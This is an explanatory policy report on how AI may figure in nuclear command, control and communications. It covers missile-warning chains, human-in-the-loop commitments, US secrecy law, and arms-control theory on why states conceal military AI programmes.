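# Military AI and nuclear weapons: why national programmes are hard to observe from outside

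## What counts as AI work linked to nuclear weapons

Nine states possess nuclear weapons. Each has a nuclear enterprise, meaning everything it uses to design, build, maintain, command and deliver those weapons. Every part of the enterprise uses computers, and some of the software may now involve artificial intelligence (AI). AI is also used outside the enterprise, in intelligence and surveillance systems whose output can reach the people who make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

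Outsiders can count missile silos on satellite images with some confidence, but they cannot say which of the nine nuclear-armed states use machine learning in their missile-warning systems. According to Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Secrecy law accounts for much of that gap. Loose vocabulary makes it worse, because people who argue over whether a state has "AI in its nuclear systems" often mean different things by both "AI" and "nuclear systems".

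### AI and older software

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined AI in 1955 as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, which is broad enough to cover almost any clever program. Machine learning is a narrower category, in which a program learns a task from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The program adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until they capture patterns in the data (training), and then applies those patterns to new input (inference). Lin stresses that people generally cannot trace how an advanced model gets from input to output by inspecting its parameters, as they could in principle by inspecting a conventional program.

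Computers were used in warning systems long before machine learning was. In the 1950s the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, to connect warning of Soviet bombers with the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) recount in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Current warning systems still rely on explicit rules. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe "rule-based AI" that identifies a launch, calculates the trajectory and passes both to human operators for validation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, instead calls the technologies that detect and track possible launches "semi-automated".

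Mishra and Reiner write that AI has been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, while Lin writes that nobody outside government knows how any state uses it in nuclear command. These claims are easier to reconcile given that Mishra and Reiner count hand-written rules as AI. When an official or a journalist reports "AI" in a nuclear system, it helps to ask whether the system learned its behaviour from data.

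### Nuclear command and the means of command

"Nuclear systems" needs the same care. Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, separates two terms that writers often run together. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which became the Pentagon's central AI office in 2018. In US doctrine, nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations. It has five functions:

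- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces and weapons.
- Planning: developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events.
- Decision-making: assessment, review and consultation over nuclear use.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute, terminate, destroy or disable.

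Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the means by which all this happens: the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people.

Not everyone keeps to this. Cortino and Murphy attach the same five functions to NC3. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review gives NC3 a different set of five, starting with detection, warning and attack characterisation. The overlap is mostly harmless, but Shanahan's version is more useful for finding AI, because a program that helps to draft strike plans serves a function of nuclear command whether or not the computer it runs on appears on a list of NC3 systems.

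### One warning, from sensor to president

Machine learning could be used in missile warning. If a long-range missile were launched from a silo at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars would then track it through the middle of its flight. From the start, the warning system's software must distinguish real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals planted by an intruder. Machine learning is good at this kind of pattern recognition, so analysing the sensor data is an obvious use for it.

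The data then flow into the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which collates readings from space and from the ground and assesses whether an attack is under way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The system relies on "dual phenomenology", a requirement for two independent sources that use different physics, such as infrared and radar. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, add that the alert is automatic once the data pass preset thresholds, provided that at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. AI could combine data from more sensors and do so faster. But it could also weaken dual phenomenology, because if one model merged the infrared and radar streams before anybody compared them, the two sources would no longer be fully independent.

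The alert goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers convene a series of conferences. In the first, they assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, the president and senior commanders join a missile attack conference. Hays puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for a missile from a nearby submarine.

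Under that pressure the participants depend on decision-support software, which sorts information, makes forecasts or proposes options for a human who decides. Much of this software already exists. Saltini and colleagues list programs that characterise threats, track the readiness of nuclear forces, and show leaders their options and the consequences of each. Other software calculates where and when each incoming weapon will land. A learned model could take over any of these jobs, or also recommend a course of action.

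In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, and the screens showed a Soviet attack. The alarm went no further than a threat assessment conference. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have read the tape as a real attack, since a realistic tape supplies the same data a real attack would. But where software sits in the chain can matter as much as its quality. Lin's argument seems right for a program that takes its input from the affected computer. It is less clear for one that reads each satellite and radar directly, because a tape loaded further down the chain would not alter those feeds.

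The next step is a decision by the president, who alone can order nuclear use. A military aide carries plans and communications equipment in a briefcase. The president proves their identity with codes from a card and selects from the available strike options. Software may have influenced those options long before the crisis. Lin mentions choosing flight paths for cruise missiles as a planning task where AI could help.

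After the decision, the command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once. Programs that compose such messages already exist, but they act only after a human has decided. Crews check that the order is authentic, and two people must act together before anything can launch. Hays thinks AI could help with authentication and with spotting anomalies, but worries that it could also remove delays that give people time to think.

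"Human in the loop" is the principle that a person must make a given decision, especially the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a person involved in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" appears to cover even the warning data, but Lin finds the scope of such promises unclear. Lin imagines a chain with no humans in it, running from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation for the president. The president would still be a human in the loop, but would have only the machine's output to go on, and people tend to defer to computers, a habit that researchers call automation bias.

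### Four groups of uses

AI work with some link to nuclear weapons extends beyond the warning chain. It falls roughly into four groups, according to where the software is used.

*Warhead design and upkeep.* OpenAI has an arrangement with Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads. Saltini and colleagues report that researchers there with security clearances test the company's reasoning models on advanced research tasks. Work on the missiles that carry the warheads is closely related. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026) describes a search for a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across some 60 disconnected systems. A mistake in either kind of work need not affect a launch decision, and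 there is usually time to catch it. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design and in weapon safety and security.

The software that characterises threats in the US attack-assessment system is the clearest example of AI work within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) itself, although public descriptions of it fit rule-based software better than machine learning.

*Nuclear-adjacent systems* lie outside the formal nuclear enterprise, but their output can shape nuclear decisions. *Left of Launch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of vision models that help analysts detect the movement of an adversary's mobile missile launchers. Such a model may belong to an intelligence agency and have no nuclear label, but it still affects whether the launchers' owner can count on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.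 Lin's example, an AI with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war, involves no nuclear user. If those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could mistake the attack for the start of a much more serious one.

*General office tools.* An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports for an assessment that then reaches a nuclear planner who doesn't know a model was used. Shanahan considers this an underestimated risk, arguably more immediate than AI inside the formal command system, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This group also includes harmless uses, such as a word processor completing a sentence in a report on delivery vehicles.

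CSIS instead sorts the field by task, into security and defence, intelligence and warning, modelling and data analysis, and logistics and maintenance. That is useful to a manager who wants to know what AI is good for. Sorting by location is more useful to an outside observer, because evidence about one location is easily mistaken for evidence about another. For example, Saltini and colleagues judge it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI into US NC3 is already under way. They base this partly on statements from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for US nuclear forces, and partly on the laboratories' dealings with AI companies. The statements are relevant, but the laboratory agreements concern research at places that design and maintain warheads, so we can learn very little from them about what runs in a warning centre.

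### Why the boundary is unclear

The four groups overlap, and the boundary of NC3 is the hardest to draw. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100. Shanahan adds that even the fullest descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of other networks, platforms and sensors that feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it.

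Many systems also have both nuclear and conventional uses, which specialists call entanglement. Some missile-warning radars also serve missile defence. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites are meant to carry nuclear orders throughout a war, but Hays notes that in practice they have mainly carried conventional traffic. A contract to put AI into a conventional communications network may therefore also put AI into NC3, and an observer may not be able to tell from the contract.

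The Pentagon's certification of NC3 systems provides a formal test of what counts. The process is rigorous and meant to show that each system will perform exactly as intended, and the main infrared warning satellites have passed it. But the directives that govern certification are classified, so outsiders cannot apply them. The test is also becoming less complete, because the United States is deploying larger constellations of satellites that may contribute to nuclear warning without certification.

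The Pathfinder program at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attack on North America, is a borderline case. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture. Mishra and Reiner present it as an example of machine learning that improves the data behind nuclear early warning. On their account, one could equally class it as nuclear-adjacent, a general surveillance tool at a command that also handles missile warning.

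These terms are also all American, and some may have no counterpart in China or Pakistan. Shanahan thinks the categories are even harder to separate in some other nuclear-armed states. According to Saltini and colleagues, India and Pakistan have more centralised arrangements with less infrastructure, and China's NC3 is simpler and has less old hardware.

### Four questions for any programme

Because the boundaries of this category are so blurred, an observer does better to ask four narrower questions than to ask whether a country uses AI in its nuclear forces. The four questions are whether the programme exists, what it does, what authority it has, and how well it works.

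Public information about Pathfinder covers its existence and general function better than its authority or performance. NORAD has acknowledged the system, which combines data that used to stay in separate systems. Its authority is less clear. Operators use it to assess threats, which sounds like decision support, but the same model could run in a system that only highlights a track on a screen or in one that raises an alarm unless somebody objects, and a description of the model would not distinguish them. The public statement on performance is that operators now assess threats faster, but it gives no rate of false alarms or missed threats.

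Even the programme's owners may be unable to answer the last question. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture all of nuclear command and NC3 in a real crisis, and crises in which leaders seriously considered nuclear use have been rare. A government can therefore test a component thoroughly and still not know how it will behave in one.

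## Why governments keep this work secret

Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how countries integrate AI into their militaries is "obviously a well-kept secret". To keep it secret, a government needs the legal power to withhold information and a reason to use it. People often confuse the two. An official who answers "that's classified" is citing the power without giving the reason, which could be to protect a fragile sensor or a contractor's code, or to hide an embarrassing lack of progress.

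### Legal means in the United States

The strictest US secrecy rule covers warheads. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it, which lawyers call "born secret". If a model at Los Alamos generated a design for a new warhead component, the output would presumably be Restricted Data immediately. The government can move information that mainly concerns the military use of the weapons, such as where they are stored, to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name.

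Most AI in warning or communications would come under ordinary classification rules. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets authorised officials classify information on certain subjects, including weapons systems, military plans, and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, if they can describe the damage that disclosure could do. The order forbids them to classify anything in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. They may also classify a list of unclassified items if the list reveals something that the separate items don't. So a full list of AI uses in NC3 could be secret even if a press release had already mentioned every entry.

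Special access programmes further restrict access to information under exceptional threat. A security clearance is not enough to see this information, because each programme has its own list of people allowed access. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of the B-21 bomber, whose details are mostly held in such a programme. By law the Pentagon reports on these programmes to the defence committees of Congress every year, but for the most sensitive information the Secretary of Defense can waive the normal report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

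Outsiders often trace a programme through its funding, but the law allows governments to hide that too. The Pentagon's published research budget has lines labelled only "Classified Programs", and the details are in documents the public cannot see. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in 2016 that there were "a lot of things in the budget that we don't talk about".

Anyone may request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold properly classified records (Exemption 1), records that another statute protects, such as Restricted Data (Exemption 3), and trade secrets and confidential business information (Exemption 4). An agency may also refuse to say whether the records exist, which is called a Glomar response. Because an agency can give this response whether or not it has the records, the response is poor evidence that a programme exists.

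Under a 2020 executive order, US agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but the order leaves out AI in defence and national security systems. Guidance from the White House budget office in 2024 and 2025 also excluded national security systems. Federal law defines these to include any system for the command and control of military forces and any equipment integral to a weapon, so the inventories exclude nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) almost by definition. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, must publish an inventory, but the exclusion also applies to its national security systems.

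These rules leave officials a lot of discretion. They could declassify a general description of AI in missile warning at any time, and they sometimes discuss this work publicly. The reasons for secrecy are therefore a better guide than the rules to what will become public.

### Helping an enemy to fool the system

Knowing how a learned model works makes it easier to deceive. A warning model that learned to recognise launches from recorded infrared data has blind spots that depend on those recordings. An enemy who knew which recordings the developers had used could look for a launch profile that the model would miss, or for a harmless object that it would mistake for a missile. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe how corrupted training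 data could skew a decision-support system's output, and how the system's opacity could lead its users into dangerous decisions. To corrupt the data, an attacker must first learn where they come from, and a contract notice can reveal that kind of detail.

The risk that an attacker could forge inputs is a good reason to hide training data, model weights and known failures. It is a much weaker reason to hide whether a country uses machine learning in missile warning, since knowing this would not tell an attacker which inputs to forge. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the general method, and they rely only on keeping the key secret. By the same standard, a warning system should remain safe even if its general purpose leaks.

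A weapon kept entirely hidden may also underperform because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions (Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*). This seems to apply quite strongly to AI, where much of the risk lies in how operators respond to the output.

### Revealing which forces can be found

Some military capabilities depend on a weakness the adversary has not noticed. Unlike a new tank, they may become useless once the adversary learns about them and fixes that weakness. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities. A program that finds hidden missile launchers could be one. If it relied on tyre tracks or the shape of a camouflage net, the crews could start covering their tracks and change the nets.

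Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, expect that a state would still reveal such an ability in peacetime when it could duplicate the ability by other means and the adversary would have trouble responding. In a 2021 International Security podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Austin Long explained that a state can reveal a capability "all day long" if it is one of many and the enemy would need years to counter it. A state will guard a unique capability most closely if the enemy could counter it cheaply. It is harder to predict what a state will do when a capability is unique but hard to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter.

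Green and Long's main evidence is the US hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, and it valued this as a rare source of warning that Moscow was preparing for a major war. American officials kept the ability secret because they thought the Soviets could counter it fairly easily. The spy John Walker and his associates in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviets then built missiles with a much longer range and kept their submarines close to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of this ability, and this time admirals discussed it in testimony to Congress. American officials had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines even if it knew that noise was the problem. One former US policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that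 the problem was too hard to overcome.

By this logic, governments should be very secretive about AI that locates nuclear forces, because opponents can respond with decoys and new movement patterns, which cost far less than a new class of submarine, and because few other methods can follow mobile launchers across a large country. The American missile-finding programme that journalists reported in 2018 was secret, which fits this theory. However, developers can retrain a model to recognise new camouflage nets and decoys, perhaps within weeks. Green and Long's two variables don't account for this difference between software and submarine tracking. A countermeasure may therefore not last, and exposure may do less harm than it seems.

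A government can also keep only part of its work secret. Holmes suggests that it can reveal a capability while hiding the technical data that would help an enemy counter it. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets see that stealth worked but fed them false information about how it worked.

If states reveal the capabilities that are replaceable and hard to counter, the military AI that a government discusses in public is a biased sample of what it has, and probably not the part it values most. Some of what it says may also be false.

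### Ambiguity and weakness

Secrecy can also hide weakness. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes British documents from the years between the world wars, when the great powers discussed inspecting one another's armed forces. The Admiralty opposed inspections. In a confidential 1932 memorandum, it admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only because other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth.

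A nuclear-armed state with poor AI also has a motive for secrecy. Its rivals may overestimate the speed of its warning system or the quality of its tracking, and it gains nothing by correcting them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a government's silence whether its programme is very advanced or disappointing.

But a rival that cannot tell what weapons a government has may assume the worst. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed United Nations inspectors for years afterwards. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared for his regime. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow it, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the office that concealed weapons work also ran Saddam's personal security. They reject the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons, citing research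 by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and plenty against it. Whichever explanation is right, senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

### Enough transparency to verify, too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq and Britain, among other cases, to support a general theory of why states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though they would often be better off doing so and saving the money. Inspectors could catch cheating if states let them in, but they would also see other things. Coe and Vaynman therefore think the standard explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is incomplete.

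In the model, State B might build a new weapon. State A can respond with something damaging or expensive, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or it can offer a deal. The deal has to meet two conditions. The risk of being caught must be high enough to deter B from cheating, which is the *transparency requirement*. A must also not learn so much from inspections that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which is the *security requirement*.

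An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. Suppose state B promises not to build an AI system that tracks state A's mobile missile launchers. The two states are in dispute over something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90 per cent of this year, so all years together are worth 10. A conflict now would leave A with 6.5 and B with 2, and destroy the remaining 1.5. If B had the tracking system, it could expect 6 from a conflict. Each yearly attempt to build the system costs B 0.1 and has a one in five chance of success.

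B's expected gain from one secret attempt is 0.9 × 0.2 × (6 − 2) − 0.1, or 0.62. But B loses the benefits of peace, worth at most 1.5, if A finds out, as it will if the attempt succeeds. If A's satellites and spies would spot only one failed attempt in ten, B's expected loss is at most 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) × 1.5, or 0.38. This is less than B's expected gain, so B has reason to cheat, and A won't agree to a deal without inspectors.

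If inspectors spotted half of the failed attempts, B's expected loss would rise to 0.81, enough to deter B. Whether the deal survives depends on what else the inspectors learn.

| | No inspectors | Inspectors learn little else | Inspectors learn a lot else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of spotting a failed attempt | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Value of conflict to A | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Value of conflict to B | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
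| B's gain from cheating in secret | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| B's expected loss from cheating | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Combined value of abandoning the deal | – | 9.45 | 10.08 |
| Outcome | B would cheat | Deal holds | No deal |

In the row on abandoning the deal, this year's settlement is worth 1. Next year, A could use what its inspectors learned to attack, which is worth 0.9 times its value of conflict. B could instead expel the inspectors and build the system openly, which is worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2) − 0.1, or 2.42. A deal has to give each side at least as much as it would get from abandoning it. In the last column, those minimums total 10.08, but there is only 10 to share.

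The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes move from the last column to the middle one. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, which began in 1985, the United States proposed access to a single Soviet production site and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing details of permitted missiles. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

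The theory may be too optimistic about AI. It assumes that enough access always makes cheating visible, which is reasonable for missiles. But inspectors with access to every computer in a command centre might still be unable to tell what an AI model was for, or whether a copy existed elsewhere. The theory also explains a narrower kind of secrecy than people sometimes use it to explain. Under it, a state has good reason to refuse inspectors, but hardly any reason to withhold a paragraph saying which tasks in its warning system involve machine learning.

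AI might also help monitor compliance with agreements by searching satellite images for violations. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that this will not always make agreements easier, because tools that are better at observing compliance can also collect more information that threatens the country being monitored.

### Why AI is harder than missiles

If the trade-off depends on what else inspectors see, some technologies should be much easier to control than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tested this on twenty-four military technologies in *Dual Use Deception*, using two measures. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must look closely, and if integration is also high, a close look exposes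 many other things.

Long-range missiles were fairly easy to cover in arms control agreements after about 1970, because the superpowers by then kept them in silos that looked nothing like civilian launch sites and used them for only a few tasks. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. But nuclear technology is isolated from the rest of the economy, so states could accept intrusive inspections. Agreement is hardest when military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is also widely used, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They include drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 in this category. States reached almost no agreements on these technologies, and the one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention,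 had serious verification problems.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked for the list of banned systems to include the US Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that verifying a comprehensive ban was impossible, and that the information disclosed to inspectors could create an "unacceptable risk".

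Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. The signs of what a system is for are in its code, and states will not show that code because similar code runs in many other systems. This is a forecast, since AI was not one of their twenty-four cases and their selection rules excluded technologies that only support or enhance other weapons.

It also isn't obvious how the forecast applies to nuclear command. Nuclear forces are among the most isolated parts of any military, which ought to make inspections less dangerous. But many US command systems carry both nuclear and conventional traffic, so inspectors looking at AI in one of them would also learn about conventional war plans. A rule might be feasible for an isolated launch-order system but not for shared satellites. Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest that states agree on behaviour rather than on which technology each may own.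 Other states can observe behaviour without seeing any code, but only after the harm has been done.

### Suppliers and their secrets

Much of the AI that armed forces now use starts in private companies. A supplier that has spent heavily on a model doesn't want its training methods made public, and Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold them. Governments also take this concern seriously in arms control. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 to protect their trade secrets. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use visits to nuclear plants for industrial espionage.

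Commercial confidentiality conceals less than military secrecy. A company can protect its weights and source code while disclosing that it has a contract and roughly what the contract is for, and many companies want this known. OpenAI's arrangement with the three US weapons laboratories, for instance, is public. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that because the technology has commercial origins, some of the standards and tests for it are already public, and negotiators can refer to those more easily than to a classified programme.

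E.J. Herold, who has worked for IBM and NATO, said on the *International Security* podcast that technology firms are used to sharing and open standards but adapt quickly to the secrecy defence clients ask for. If that is right, the silence about nuclear AI is probably due more to those clients' wishes than to trade secrets.

### Governments without a full list

Governments may sometimes appear secretive because they lack the information themselves. Congress required the JAIC to count the Pentagon's AI projects, and it delivered a first inventory in April 2021. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) lists some of the totals: 215 projects in the Navy, 80 in the Air Force, 33 in the Marine Corps, and about 125 in other organisations, including combatant commands such as STRATCOM. The inventory excluded classified projects. It also excluded projects funded from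 operations and maintenance accounts, because the Pentagon couldn't yet track AI spending in that much detail.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the inventory in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) for lacking a plan that showed how it would be completed. Officials said later phases would deal with the missing classified work. GAO also examined nine of the Pentagon's AI strategies and plans. None fully covered the resources involved or the risks of adopting AI; four had nothing on resources and five had nothing on risks. The public cannot read all nine, because the Navy's annex to the main AI strategy is secret. GAO's full findings are also unavailable to the public. GAO issued a sensitive version of its report in February 2022, and the public version, released a month later, omits how the Pentagon built its inventory and what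 it planned to do next.

The Pentagon has since dealt with most of the recommendations. In September 2023 it issued a common vocabulary for AI. Until then, for the first five years of the JAIC and its successor, offices could report "AI projects" without a shared definition of the term. After an executive order of October 2023, the White House budget office asked for a plan to track AI investments. The Pentagon supplied a roadmap with milestones and completion dates, and GAO closed its recommendation on that basis, but the closure doesn't show that anyone has finished an inventory. A recommendation to define responsibilities for AI work was still open after August 2025, when the Pentagon reorganised its central AI office before issuing the directive GAO was waiting for.

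Special access programmes further limit what even government officials can see. A few Pentagon officials may see all of the Pentagon's programmes but not those of the intelligence agencies, and the reverse is true for many intelligence officials. Green and Long conclude that the number of people with a full picture is "very, very small", and that these people are usually senior and busy.

How far officials' own ignorance explains their silence on nuclear AI depends on where the software is used. The Pentagon certifies nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems one by one, so somebody should know what runs in the core of the warning chain, and ignorance is a weak explanation there. It is much more plausible for an intelligence agency's surveillance model if the output reaches nuclear planners through three other offices, or for a language model that an analyst uses to draft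 a summary.

### The case for disclosure

An ability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Green and Long illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but hasn't yet told anyone. A country whose AI made its retaliation more certain, for example by rerouting launch orders around damaged communications, would likewise want the enemy to believe it had this ability. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses US aircraft such as the B-2 bomber and the F-117 as examples of how a government can deliberately reveal new capabilities to influence a rival.

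Analysts disagree about whether to reveal a secret during a crisis. Long sees limited value in it, because the opponent can back down, repair its weakness and return two years later. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* is more positive, and describes how a revelation can substitute for military action, reduce the risk when both sides are threatening each other, or compensate for weakness on the battlefield. For AI in missile warning, peacetime seems the better time either way, because a government would cause widespread alarm if it first announced during a crisis that a new model was helping to judge whether it was under attack.

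Disclosure can also reassure rivals. West German officials worried about industrial espionage, but in 1967 they recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe explain that this worked because nuclear plants revealed little about the rest of the country's military power, so one cannot assume the same for AI. But a state could get some of the benefit without inspections by publishing which steps of its warning process a person must complete. Rivals could then compare its behaviour with that statement, and would learn nothing about how to fool its sensors. They would still have to decide whether to believe the statement, and proposals for checking such statements are at an early stage.

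Secrecy can also delay arms control. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019), a working paper last revised in May 2026, examines why states usually try to control a weapon only after somebody has it. Canfil argues that a state which leads in a technology keeps it secret to stop others from copying it, but this also prevents each side from judging how far the other has come. By the time the leader discovers that a rival is close behind, the technology is already emerging or in service, and the time when an agreement would have been easier to reach has passed. Early control appeals only to a leader that has reason to expect a short lead. Canfil supports this argument with a formal model, two little-known cases (weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea) and data on early agreements since 1850.

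*The Opacity Trap* (Canfil, 2026) also addresses why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Perry World House cites it on states' wish to keep their options open while a technology is new. The centre accepts that this wish is a real obstacle to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons but thinks that people overstate such obstacles. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover systems that will still be changing for years. If so, there is more time than Canfil's theory suggests, though it doesn't help much if governments spend it not knowing where their rivals stand.

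The last argument for disclosure is that a government's own citizens pay for these systems and would suffer from their failures. Oversight doesn't always require publication. Members of Congress can read a sensitive audit that the public cannot, and some secrets would lose their value if published. But compartments weaken this kind of oversight too. Green and Long describe classified war games in which participants lacked access to the relevant programmes and had to trust that certain capabilities, which one person who ran such games called "magic pixie dust", existed and would work.

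In 2020 the House Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review what the Pentagon had done to examine the effects, risks and efficiencies of AI in the nuclear mission. GAO said in a footnote to its 2022 report that it would address the request separately.

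## What the Pentagon's AI offices list as priorities, 2018 to 2026

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to bring AI into use across the armed forces. The JAIC and the office that replaced it have since published several lists of their main projects, which are the nearest thing to an official account of what the US military wants from AI. None of the lists mentions nuclear weapons. The lists were never meant to be complete, and nuclear work could be missing for several reasons, so its absence does not show that the Pentagon's AI staff stay away from it.

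### The first four initiatives

The JAIC had two kinds of project. National mission initiatives dealt with problems that several armed services shared, and the JAIC ran these itself. Component mission initiatives solved a particular problem for one part of the Pentagon, known as a component. The component remained in charge, and the JAIC helped with funding, data management and other support, according to its website. The best-known component initiative was Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video. It belonged to the under secretary of defense for intelligence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD's New AI Center Ramps Up* (2019).

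Jill Crisman, the JAIC's chief scientist, presented four national initiatives at a conference in Baltimore on 16 May 2019:

- *Predictive maintenance*: forecasting when parts will fail. The JAIC began with the H-60 helicopters of US Special Operations Command.
- *Humanitarian aid and disaster relief*: mapping wildfires in real time. Crisman said firefighters were planning with data at least 24 hours old.
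- *Cyberspace*: detecting intrusions, mapping networks and spotting misused accounts.
- *Robotic process automation*: having software do repetitive office work, which Crisman said "isn't strictly AI".

Only the first two had been public before. The trade publication C4ISRNET, which described the JAIC as "shrouded in secrecy", noted that less was known about the component initiatives.

None of these four descriptions concerns nuclear weapons, but they describe kinds of software rather than military missions, and nuclear forces can use the same software. The JAIC planned to adapt its helicopter maintenance tools to gas turbine engines, and the Air Force has since looked for AI to help maintain its Minuteman III missiles. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, give the protection of NC3 against cyber attack as an example of current AI work in US nuclear operations,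 and someone doing that work could truthfully list it under "cyberspace".

### Shanahan on nuclear command

In September 2019 Jack Shanahan, then the JAIC's director, spoke at an intelligence conference at Georgetown University. He said he supported AI in the Defense Department as strongly as anyone, but added that "there is one area where I pause", which was nuclear command and control. He had read a recent article arguing that the United States needed a "dead hand", like the Soviet system designed to order a nuclear launch automatically if the country's leaders had been killed. He replied, "No. We do not." Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, which covered the speech, also reported that the JAIC was not involved in modernising NC3.

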